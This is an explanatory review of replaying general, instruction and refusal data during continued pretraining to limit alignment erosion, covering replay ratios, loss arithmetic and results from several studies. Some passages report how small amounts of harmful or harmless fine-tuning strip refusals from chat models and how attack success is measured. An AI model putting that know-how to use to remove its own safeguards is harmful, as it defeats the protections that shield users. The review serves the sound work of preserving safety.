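# Replaying instruction and safety data during continued pretraining

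## What continued pretraining changes in a chat model, and what replay is

Continued pretraining is the further training of an existing language model on a large body of raw text, usually from one field or one language. Developers use it to teach a general model clinical vocabulary or improve its Chinese, for example, at a fraction of the cost of building a new model. Afterwards, a chat model may be worse at holding a conversation and refusing harmful requests, a loss known as alignment erosion. The most direct remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes data similar to the model's earlier training data into the new text, so that training reinforces the old behaviour while adding new knowledge.

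### The order of training and the two starting points

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, divide ordinary training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in books, websites and papers. Training lowers a number called the loss, which for a sequence of T tokens is

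L = −(1/T) Σ log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

The pretraining loss is small when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions.

The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the base model on pairs of instructions and responses. It uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, applied to the response given the instruction. The last stage uses human judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A model that has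 been through these later stages is a chat model.

Continued pretraining uses the original pretraining loss and can start from a base model or a chat model. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They collected about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, then trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on up to 1 billion tokens from those articles. The chat model's score on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions, fell from 35.30% to 29.21% after the first 100 million tokens and to 22.55% after the full billion. The base model's score was already low and changed little, going from 9.06% to 9.80%.

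Jindal and colleagues conclude that developers should train the base model on the new text and align it afterwards, rather than train the chat model further. The companies behind Llama and Qwen do not publish their instruction data, so an outside developer who follows this advice must collect new data or transfer the alignment with a chat vector, the difference in weights between a chat model and its base. Sometimes the base model is not available because the developers released only the tuned version. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, give Phi-4 as an example.

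Whether instruction and safety data counts as replay also depends on the starting model. A chat model has already learned from conversations and refusals, so adding more of them to its continued pretraining is replay in the strict sense. For a base model, such examples are new. Some researchers introduce this material even earlier, in the original pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) did this with tags marking harmful text, in models of 1.7 billion parameters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that its early alignment data lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points but left IFEval largely unchanged. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that a model's habit of reflecting on safety disappeared quickly under further tuning if it was learned only after pretraining, but lasted better if it was learned both during and after. These results help show when to teach safety, but they are much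 weaker evidence on whether replay can preserve it in a chat model that has already learned it.

### Why harmless text can erode alignment

When a model trains on raw documents, the loss falls as the model gets better at continuing them. In a newspaper report of a burglary, for example, the next sentence is not a refusal. The loss on these documents does not measure the model's tendency to refuse, so training on them does not correct that tendency if it weakens.

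This shows only that refusal is unprotected. The weights behind it might still survive unchanged, and the evidence on how much damage raw text does is mixed. Zhang, Mai and Flek trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on a set of news articles and then asked it questions about them. Its score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 34.71 to 0.2. With LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, the same articles raised the score to 37.19, and full training barely changed the score of a smaller Qwen model. Recasting the text as instructions and responses, for instance by asking the model to fill in a missing phrase, beat plain next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons, so the dialogue format seems to offer some protection. These are single runs on small models, though, and neither this study nor that of Jindal and colleagues tested refusals.

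For refusals, the main evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the data are short instruction and response pairs. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that alignment mostly changes how a response begins. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions. The corresponding base model answered 68.6% of them harmfully, but only 2.1% when its responses were forced to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When the chat model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. A token-by-token comparison of the two models' predictions along harmful answers also showed the largest differences at the first few positions.

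If refusal depends on so few tokens, a small change there could remove it. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps (weight updates). Harmless data raised the rate less, but also quickly. Ten steps on a dialogue-summarising dataset brought it to 22.1%, and ten steps on a database-query dataset brought it to 13.6%. More than 600 steps added only a few points to either figure.

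Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the damage comes from a mismatch in how responses begin. Alignment makes the chat model very confident that a helpful response opens with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new datasets go straight to the answer. Training therefore makes large corrections at the opening tokens, which may also affect the refusals that start in the same place. In a side experiment that fits this hypothesis well, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps reduced harmful answers after training on the summarising data from 23.4% to 3.8%. Harmless data does not do this much damage to every model, since Gemma 1.1 7B, Google's chat model, stayed below 3% on the same datasets without special treatment.

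In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested which harmless training examples most weaken a chat model's safety. They sorted Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with responses, by gradient size, which is roughly how much each example would change the model's weights. They then trained chat models on 3,000 of these examples at a time. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack success rate (the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully) rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% after a random draw and to 5.8% after examples near the median. The order was the same for Llama 3.1 8B.

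The large-gradient examples mostly had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens against 54.6 for the middle group. Many came from classification and short question-answering tasks, where a chat model would normally write at length. Training on them also left the model's predictions closer to those of its base model. Bach and colleagues read this as consistent with "elastic reversion", the idea that an aligned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour because it saw far more pretraining data than alignment data. They are rightly cautious about this reading, because the gradients pointed towards the base model only weakly, and only in the final layer.

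The two accounts leave open whether large steps or particular examples cause most of the damage. Smaller early steps nearly eliminated the problem for Qi and colleagues. Bach and colleagues took a comparable measure, capping the size of each update, but on Qwen 2.5 this lowered the attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%. The results don't contradict each other, because the models, data and training methods all differed.

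Applying any of this to raw text is conjecture, since none of these experiments tested it. A news article or a statute has no assistant's opening line, so the mismatch that Qi and colleagues describe has no obvious counterpart there. The elastic account applies more naturally. Raw documents look far more like pretraining data than Dolly does, so we would expect a stronger slide. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) gives a plainer description that can be applied to raw text with some confidence. It treats the loss of safety after harmless tuning on mathematics, sentiment and code data as ordinary catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones.

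Researchers developed replay to counter forgetting, but it may not preserve refusals the way it preserves other skills. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that adding safety data to later tuning does not reliably preserve safety, and they suspect that the stock wording of refusals is the cause. In their experiments, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as it learned a fixed, unrelated sentence, matching either almost perfectly within roughly 100 steps, which looks more like memorising a string than learning to judge requests. They then wrote safety responses that explain what is wrong with each particular request, and these lasted better through further harmless tuning. Even so, a Mistral 7B model trained this way gave harmful responses to 10.5% of test prompts before the further tuning and 70.1% after it.

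### The mixed loss and its arithmetic

Replay changes the training objective in a simple way. If r is the replay ratio, the share of training tokens that come from replayed data, the loss becomes

L = (1 − r) L_domain + r L_replay

where L_domain is the average loss per token on the new text and L_replay the average on the old kind of data. At r = 0 this is plain continued pretraining. As r grows, changes that hurt the old behaviour cost more, and the model spends less of its training on the new field.

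The choice of data for L_replay matters as much as r. General replay uses ordinary pretraining text, such as web pages and books, and protects broad knowledge and fluency. Instruction replay uses instructions with responses, or whole conversations. Refusal replay pairs harmful requests with safe responses. A developer can combine all three. General replay alone doesn't train the model to refuse, and instruction replay does so only if its instructions include harmful ones.

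In a run of 10 billion tokens with r = 5%, replay uses 500 million tokens and leaves 9.5 billion for the domain. A developer who wants the full 10 billion domain tokens must lengthen the run to about 10.53 billion. Either change is small, and web text for replay is easy to find.

A set of 1,000 refusal examples at 200 tokens each comes to 200,000 tokens, or 0.002% of the run. The developer would have to repeat the whole set 50 times to reach 0.1%, and 2,500 times to fill the 5% with refusals alone. Writing 50,000 different examples would reach 0.1% without repetition. If Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues are right about stock refusals, writing more examples should be safer than repeating the set, because 50 passes over the same 1,000 refusals are likely to teach the model a fixed string. This is an inference from their fine-tuning results, and they did not test it in a long run on raw text.

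Published ratios are hard to compare because researchers count different things. In an experiment on making refusals more robust, Qi and colleagues implemented a safety-data weight of 0.2 by drawing 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones for each batch, so safety data made up 20% of the examples. Suppose the 64 were instead news articles of 650 tokens, the average that Jindal and colleagues report, and each refusal example had 200 tokens. Replay would then make up 3,200 of the batch's 44,800 tokens, or 7.1%. With documents of 4,000 tokens, it would make up 1.2% of the tokens but still 20% of the examples.

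The ratio also depends on which tokens count toward the loss. Instruction tuning usually computes the loss only on the response, with the user's request as context. If 50 of the 200 tokens in each refusal example belong to the request, the 7.1% above falls to about 5.5% of the tokens that train the model. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) instead computed the loss on every token, including requests. Its domain runs also attached instruction pairs to all of the raw text, so counting by document would give 100%. A ratio therefore means little without the unit being counted, the length of the examples and which tokens the loss includes.

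### What the tests measure

Four kinds of test recur in this literature. One is IFEval, which measures instruction following. It has about 500 prompts, none involving harm, built from 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. The strictest score counts a prompt as passed only if the model obeyed every instruction in it.

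To measure harmful answers, researchers send the model a list of dangerous requests and report the attack success rate. Studies use different lists and judges. Bach and colleagues use the 520 requests of AdvBench, with the classifier Llama Guard 3 as judge, and add HarmBench, which includes requests disguised or optimised to get past a refusal. Qi and colleagues have GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and count only the 5s. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also use a five-point scale but count everything from 3 upwards. A rate of 10% in one study might be 20% under another's rules, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

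Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Measuring it helps identify models that achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. A model whose output has collapsed into nonsense might also have a rate of zero. Domain tests measure the abilities that continued pretraining was meant to improve, such as answering medical exam questions, solving mathematics problems, or understanding text in the new language.

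A model's score can fall on one of these tests and rise on another. In the experiment by Jindal and colleagues, the chat model lost more than a third of its IFEval score, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, rose from 63.83% to 65.52%. Its accuracy on school mathematics dropped by almost 20 points under strict matching of the answer but by only 7 under a second scoring rule, so much of the apparent loss probably came from how it presented answers. Models with similar task scores can also differ widely in safety. Bach and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on four harmless datasets in turn and compared ways of preserving its safety. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions gave an average task score of 61.0% and an attack success rate of 33.5%, while their own method of selecting examples gave 60.9% and 10.2%.

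## Llama 2 Chat trained on Chinese text with no replay

To judge what replay adds, we need a case without it. Li and Lee published one in January 2024, in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*. They took Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had already put through instruction tuning and RLHF, and continued its pretraining on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages. With 4 million tokens per batch, this took about 250 weight updates, all at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Several generations of models have replaced Llama 2 since its release in 2023, so the pattern of what declined and what survived is more useful than the exact figures, which may not carry over to a current model.

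### What declined and what held

Li and Lee gave the model 2,000 sentences from TED talks as prompts, in English and in Chinese, and recorded which language it responded in and how much it repeated itself. Before the training on Chinese text, it responded to Chinese prompts in Chinese only 0.95% of the time. Afterwards it did so 83.5% of the time, but many of the responses were repetitive. In response to a question about Mexico City, the new model wrote that the city had a long history and rich cultural resources, then wrote it twice more in almost the same words. On Chinese prompts, the share of four-token sequences that duplicated an earlier one rose from 0.103 to 0.552. On English prompts, it rose only from 0.080 to 0.137. In the Chinese training corpus the share was 0.141, so the model did not copy the repetition from its training text.

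Li and Lee measured toxicity with ToxiGen, a set of hostile and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. The model responds to each statement, and a classifier decides whether the response is toxic. The classifier works only on English, so they first machine-translated the model's Chinese output, which may have hidden or added some toxicity. The share of toxic responses rose from 0.22% to 5.74% on Chinese prompts, but only from 0.03% to 0.05% on English prompts.

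English performance also declined on TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to true answers when a question invites a common misconception. The English score fell from 44.6 to 40.2, while the Chinese score fell less, from 49.7 to 48.5.

Knowledge held up much better. The MMLU score rose from 46.6% to 49.1%, scores on two English tests of science and common sense fell by 1 to 2 points, and the score on a Chinese exam rose from 32.9% to 33.4%. Li and Lee rightly call these differences subtle. Training on a billion tokens got the model to write in Chinese but barely improved its Chinese exam score.

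Some of the decline looks like a return to the base model, as the elastic account of forgetting predicts. The base version of Llama 2 7B repeats itself heavily (0.796 on Chinese prompts) and scores 39.0 on English TruthfulQA. Relative to these scores, continued pretraining undid about two thirds of the chat model's advantage on Chinese repetition and about four fifths of its advantage on English truthfulness. But the base model's output was toxic on 24.8% of Chinese prompts and 20.3% of English ones, so continued pretraining left most of the chat model's protection against toxicity intact in Chinese and practically all of it in English. These comparisons are rough because the base model received its prompts without the chat format.

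The original chat model answered almost every Chinese prompt in English, so its Chinese toxicity figure of 0.22% probably describes English output. Its alignment may always have been weaker in Chinese, in which case the new training exposed that weakness by making the model respond in Chinese. Li and Lee did not make the original model respond in Chinese, so their data can't show whether the training weakened the model's alignment or exposed an existing weakness. If it mainly exposed an existing weakness, replaying English refusals might do little for a model that now responds in Chinese, and the developer would need Chinese examples as well.

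### Freezing layers and adding adapters

Li and Lee then tried to protect the model without changing the training data. One group of methods freezes part of the network's weights while the rest train. They froze the first ten layers, then the last ten. They also froze either the attention modules (which move information between tokens) or the feed-forward modules (which process each token separately), or froze everything in each layer except one of these.

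The other group uses adapters, small sets of new weights added to a frozen model. Li and Lee applied LoRA to two of the attention matrices in each layer. They also tested IA3, which has even fewer weights and only rescales some of the model's internal signals by learned factors. They trained both adapters at the original learning rate and at ten times that rate.

The table orders their results on Chinese prompts by how often the model responded in Chinese.

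| Version | Weights trained | Responses in Chinese | Toxic output | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | none | 0.95% | 0.22% | 0.103 |
| IA3, low rate | 0.009% | 1.10% | 0.17% | 0.109 |
| IA3, high rate | 0.009% | 4.05% | 0.11% | 0.143 |
| LoRA, low rate | 0.062% | 28.85% | 0.79% | 0.244 |
| Attention frozen | 68.1% | 58.50% | 3.15% | 0.401 |
| Only feed-forward trained | 64.2% | 58.60% | 3.39% | 0.409 |
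| Only attention trained | 31.9% | 61.95% | 3.27% | 0.441 |
| Feed-forward frozen | 35.8% | 63.80% | 3.31% | 0.443 |
| Last ten layers frozen | 70.0% | 76.25% | 4.69% | 0.524 |
| Everything trained | 100% | 83.50% | 5.74% | 0.552 |
| First ten layers frozen | 70.0% | 89.20% | 7.12% | 0.599 |
| LoRA, high rate | 0.062% | 90.85% | 7.97% | 0.621 |

The variants that kept toxicity low also adopted Chinese the least. Repetition rises with each row down the table, and so does toxicity, with small exceptions. LoRA shows the tradeoff most clearly. At the low learning rate, only 0.79% of its output was toxic, but it responded in Chinese only 28.85% of the time. At the high learning rate, it responded in Chinese 90.85% of the time, but 7.97% of its output was toxic, more than when every weight was trained. LoRA trained only 0.062% as many weights, so training few weights does not by itself prevent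 toxic output.

We can roughly correct for the language of the responses. If all the toxic output came from Chinese responses, and each model responded in Chinese as often on ToxiGen as on the TED sentences, then about 6.9% of the fully trained model's Chinese responses would be toxic, against 5.2% to 5.8% for the four variants that froze modules. This improvement is modest, and much smaller than the uncorrected drop from 5.74% to a little over 3%. The corrected rate is 2.7% for low-rate LoRA and 8.8% for high-rate LoRA, so low-rate LoRA may have offered some real protection, though it also learned less.

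Li and Lee conclude that straightforward methods do not solve the problem, which is fair for the methods they tried. However, they measured the damage without replay and did not test how much of it replay would have prevented. They also used only one model and one corpus. ToxiGen tests whether a model produces hateful language in response to a statement, so a model could do well on it and still help with a crime when asked.

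### Does the damage persist in newer models?

More recent work has found milder forgetting of knowledge. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 base models with the coding and mathematics models their developers made from them by continued pretraining. They tracked individual questions because a model's average score can stay level while it loses some facts and gains others. They measured forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly after it.

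Some of those flips come from lucky guesses. If a model's accuracy on questions with k options is a before training and b afterwards, Harmon and colleagues estimate the flips due to chance as

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

and subtract them. For a model that goes from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, this removes about 2% of the questions.

After this correction, the four coding models had forgotten 6.4% to 8.0% of the questions and the mathematics model 12.9%. The 2026 conference version of the paper classifies 10% to 20% as moderate forgetting and anything below that as low. But the 7B base model could answer only an estimated 60.4% of the questions, so the coding model made from it lost about an eighth of those answers and the mathematics model about a fifth. The same coding model also gained answers to 6.2% of the questions, so its average score would not show most of the loss.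 Li and Lee's steady MMLU score could hide similar losses and gains.

Harmon and colleagues rate the forgetting in Li and Lee's study as "high" and suggest that current recipes avoid much of the damage found in earlier research. That may be true of knowledge, but Li and Lee's study is a weak comparison, because its knowledge scores hardly fell either. The decline was in behaviour, and Harmon and colleagues left their safety and truthfulness tests out of every comparison involving a base model, so the two results do not conflict. A base model needs worked examples in its prompt to answer in the right format, and those examples would bias a test of its default behaviour.

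Where Harmon and colleagues examined behaviour, their results were closer to Li and Lee's. Without worked examples in the prompt, a coding model might answer a question about a US president and then add program code. Forgetting appeared large without examples and much smaller with them, so the model had retained much of the knowledge but had more trouble using it. They also tried averaging the 7B coding model's weights with those of its base model, which needs no replay data, but even a small share of the base weights made performance worse.

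In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) measured English safety before and after training chat models on raw text. They trained the 7B and 13B chat versions of OLMo 2, an open model family, on 200 million tokens in each of five languages: Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. They measured safety with the test suite that accompanies Tülu 3, a published recipe for instruction and safety training. When they trained every weight, the average score over the five languages fell from 0.851 to 0.797 for the 7B model and from 0.821 to 0.737 for the 13B model. The suite's score averages several tests, so we can't convert the drop into an attack success rate.

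Instruction following fell much further. The smaller model's IFEval score dropped from 67.5% to 45.6% and the larger one's from 76.3% to 44.8%, similar to the drop Jindal and colleagues saw as they trained Llama 3 on more news text. So a newer model lost both safety and dialogue ability, on a fifth of the tokens that Li and Lee used. The English safety loss also suggests that Li and Lee's flat English toxicity figure is weak evidence that refusals were preserved.

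Yamaguchi and colleagues found the same weakness in adapters. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, kept the 7B model's IFEval score at 66.9% and its safety score at 0.824. But it scored only 19.9 on translation from English into the new languages, no better than the original model's 20.1. Full training scored 30.7. Freezing half the weights at random gave a better balance, with a translation score of 29.8, IFEval at 62.1% and safety at 0.826.

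The paper's own method freezes the half of a weight matrix's columns with the highest importance scores, where a column is all the weights applied to one input signal. Before training, the researchers run 500 examples of the model's original instruction data through it and score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it. They then add up the scores in each column. With this method, the 7B model kept an IFEval score of 66.9% and a safety score of 0.850, and its translation score rose to 31.0, slightly higher than with full training. The 13B model's safety score fell only from 0.821 to 0.805.

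This is much better than anything in Li and Lee's table, and it suggests that the trade-off between learning a language and keeping alignment is not fixed. Much of the benefit came from the choice of columns, since freezing the same number at random left the 7B model's IFEval score at 60.8%. The method still needs instruction data, though only to decide which weights to protect. In a run on Igbo, a public instruction set called Alpaca worked about as well as OLMo's own data, which is encouraging for developers who cannot get the original. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test replay but suggest combining it with their method in future work.

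But their safety tests were all in English, and Li and Lee found the rise in toxicity almost entirely in the new language. An earlier paper by the same group, *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024), trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chat models on raw text in seven new languages. It then tested safety in those languages with translated versions of TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and a set of implicit hate speech. Like Li and Lee's tests, these cover truthfulness and hateful language, so they do not show whether a chat model still refuses harmful requests in the language it has just learned.

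## How much general text to replay and what it costs the domain

Li and Lee measured what a chat model loses during continued pretraining without any safeguards. Replaying general text is the simplest safeguard because it requires no conversations or refusals. Most experiments that vary the replay ratio use base models and measure their loss on old and new text, so we can learn a good deal from them about knowledge but very little about refusals.

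### Where the 5% and 25% ratios come from

Common starting points are 5% replay when the new text resembles the old and 25% when it is in a new language. Both figures come from *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, by Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024). They pretrained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English dataset of web pages, books, papers and code. They then continued its training on either SlimPajama, which has 300 billion tokens of English text from many of the same sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages.

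The total number of tokens stayed fixed, so each replayed token took the place of a new one. Ibrahim and colleagues call this compute-equivalent replay.

They also changed the learning rate, which is usually very low by the end of pretraining. A model kept at that low rate learned the German text least well, so they raised the rate to its original peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and lowered it again over the run. The model then learned more of the new text but also forgot more of the old, which made replay necessary.

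The table gives the final losses. The last row is for a model trained from scratch on both datasets, an alternative to continued pretraining that takes more compute.

| Replay ratio | Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
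| 25% | not run | not run | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Trained from scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

The model's Pile loss was 2.17 before continued pretraining. Each 0.1 rise in loss lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct next token by about 10% on average. Without replay, that probability fell on Pile text by about 24% after training on SlimPajama and by 75% after training on German. Replacing just 1% of the German text with Pile text prevented more than half of the increase in Pile loss and raised the German loss by only 0.01.

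Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% replay for SlimPajama and 25% for German because higher ratios barely improved the average of the two losses and left less room for new tokens. At these ratios, the average loss equalled that of a model trained from scratch in the German run and was within 0.02 of it in the SlimPajama run.

In the German runs, 25% replay also limited the drop in the model's score on English benchmarks, which fell from 33.95% to 32.48% with replay and to 29.20% without it. The German scores are harder to interpret because a model this small was close to guessing on most of the German tests.

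The 5% ratio also worked in a 10-billion-parameter model. The model's Pile loss rose from 1.75 to 1.98 without replay but only to 1.79 with it, and its SlimPajama loss was 2.00 either way. The researchers did not repeat the German experiment at this size, so the 25% figure comes only from the small model.

Other developers have replayed more. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 30% replay when it trained DeepSeek-V2 on a further 6 trillion tokens to improve its coding, and that Glorioso and colleagues used 60% in a final stage of 50 billion high-quality tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend trying several ratios in short runs, since the differences appear early.

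These percentages also don't show how much old text the model sees. The German run at 1% replayed 2 billion Pile tokens, ten times the whole corpus that Yamaguchi and colleagues used for each language. One percent of that corpus would be only 2 million tokens, and these results don't show that so little text would protect a model equally well.

### The trade-off as a curve

With a fixed token budget, more replay lowers the Pile loss but raises the German loss, and the reduction in Pile loss shrinks relative to the increase in German loss as the replay share grows. Going from no replay to 1% lowers the Pile loss by 0.73 and raises the German loss by about 0.01. Going from 10% to 25% lowers the Pile loss by 0.13 and raises the German loss by 0.03, and going from 25% to 50% lowers the Pile loss by 0.09 and raises the German loss by 0.06.

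Diminishing returns on both kinds of text would produce this shape. The first replayed tokens correct the worst forgetting, and later ones correct less. A model trained on 190 billion tokens of German gains little from another 10 billion, so replacing those 10 billion with English barely lowers its German performance. Replacing half of the German text lowers it more.

The best replay ratio depends on how much the developer values the domain. If both losses count equally, 50% replay is the best of the tested ratios for German. If the German loss counts twice as much, 25% is best, and if it counts six times as much, 10% is best. So a developer who mainly wants a good German model has reason to use less than the 25% that Ibrahim and colleagues chose.

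Gu and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, treat the choice as a constraint. They call a mixture feasible if the model learns the domain while its general ability stays within an acceptable limit. The critical mixture ratio (CMR) is the largest feasible share of domain text. In simplified form, if d is the domain's share of the tokens and ε is the largest increase in general loss that the developer will accept, then

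CMR = the largest d for which L_general(after) − L_general(before) ≤ ε

We can roughly estimate how much replay is needed from the table by Ibrahim and colleagues. If the developer accepts an increase of 0.1 in the Pile loss, the limit is 2.27. For SlimPajama, which is also English, 1% replay is enough (2.26), leaving 99% for the domain. German, a new language for the model, needs about 40% replay, interpolating between a loss of 2.33 at 25% and 2.24 at 50%, which leaves only 60% for the domain.

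Gu and colleagues fit curves that predict the loss at any mixture and run length, without testing every ratio. They then solve for the number of tokens at which a given mixture becomes feasible. For a 460-million-parameter model learning from academic papers, the range of feasible mixtures widened as the run grew longer. They suggest that the critical ratio would approach 1 with unlimited data and compute, though nobody can test this in a real run.

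### Adding replay without removing new text

A developer who can train for longer can add replay without giving up any domain text. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. They added replayed text on top of the new text, so a 25% replay ratio raised the compute per new token by a third and a 50% ratio doubled it.

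Researchers have combined replay with gradient alignment. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradients for a French batch and an English batch point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a step that improves the model's French also improves its English. A negative dot product means the gradients point in opposing directions, so the same step damages the model's English.

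Their method, meta-experience replay, works as follows:

1. Fill 25% or 50% of each batch with random samples of earlier text, which the researchers store on disk, and the rest with new text.
2. Update the weights on this mixed batch in the usual way.
3. After every 500 batches, go back to the weights from 500 batches ago and keep only a tenth of the change since then.

The third step is an existing technique called Reptile. If θ_old is the earlier set of weights and θ_now the current one, the model continues from

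θ_new = θ_old + 0.1 × (θ_now − θ_old)

Mathematical analysis of Reptile has shown that, for small learning rates, it approximately minimises

Σ_i [ L(B_i) − β Σ_{j<i} g_i · g_j ]

where B_i is the i-th batch, g_i is its gradient and β is the learning rate. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second rewards positive dot products, so the method favours changes that help several batches at once. It adds almost no compute because it runs only once every 500 batches.

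Replay and Reptile each lowered the final loss averaged over the three languages. For the 6-billion-parameter model, this loss was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%. Adding Reptile to the 25% run lowered it to 0.91. For the three smaller models, adding Reptile at 25% replay lowered the loss by 0.05 to 0.11. Abbes and colleagues conclude that 25% replay is a better use of compute than a larger model, but that raising replay from 25% to 50% is a worse use of compute than a larger model.

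However, these averages combine how well a model learned each language with how much it later forgot. The next table separates the two for English, without Reptile. Each cell gives the loss just after the English stage, then the loss after the French and German stages.

| Parameters | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.60 → 4.70 | 3.20 → 4.03 | 3.00 → 3.60 |
| 560 million | 3.30 → 4.20 | 2.90 → 3.53 | 2.55 → 3.12 |
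| 1 billion | 3.00 → 3.70 | 2.50 → 2.78 | 2.30 → 2.50 |
| 6 billion | 1.90 → 2.00 | 1.20 → 1.30 | 1.10 → 1.17 |

Replay clearly reduced forgetting in the three smaller models. With 25% replay, the 1-billion-parameter model's English loss rose by 0.28 instead of 0.70. In the largest model, forgetting was 0.10 with or without 25% replay. Replay greatly improved that model's average loss, but almost all of the improvement was already there before French training began, when there was no earlier language to replay. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that replay prevents forgetting at that size.

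The effect on new languages was also uneven. The German loss of the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 2.00 without replay to 2.22 with 25% replay and 2.33 with 50%, even though the amount of German text stayed the same. In the 6-billion-parameter model, it fell from 1.10 to 0.90 and then 0.80. Because these results vary so much between model sizes, those of Ibrahim and colleagues are a better guide to how much replay harms performance in the new domain.

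### When the original text is unavailable

Ibrahim and colleagues could replay the Pile because they had trained their model on it. Most companies that release a model's weights do not publish its pretraining data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested two replacements for that data: text from another public dataset and text that the model generates itself.

They add a replay term to the training loss,

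L_total = L_domain + λ L_replay

where λ sets how much replay counts. They try two versions of L_replay. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text. The other is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model. At each position in the replayed text, the penalty is

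KL = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability from the model in training. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

The difference between the two versions matters when the original model gave the replayed text a low probability. Suppose it gave the next word in a sentence a probability of 10%. Next-token training would raise that probability, teaching the model something new. The KL penalty discourages any change from 10%, which preserves the old prediction.

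To generate replay text, Marek and colleagues give the frozen copy only the marker that opens a document, then sample the rest one token at a time. This works even for a small chat model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Although the model was trained to hold conversations after pretraining, its first three samples look like pretraining data. They begin like a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

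On text generated by the original model, the next-token loss and the KL penalty have the same average effect, because the tokens were sampled from that model's probabilities. The KL penalty is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of all possible tokens, while the next-token loss uses only the token that was sampled.

In the main test on base models, the researchers trained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was original or generated, and the next-token loss did nearly as well. LoRA learned less and forgot more than full training, which fits Li and Lee's finding that adapters do not reliably prevent forgetting.

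Describing these runs requires both the replay ratio and λ, the weight on the replay loss. By default, the replay batch was a quarter the size of the domain batch, so replay made up 20% of the tokens. But λ was 10, so if each loss is an average over its own batch, replay had ten times the weight of the domain text, or about 91% of the total. A developer who copied the 20% but left λ at 1 would get much weaker protection.

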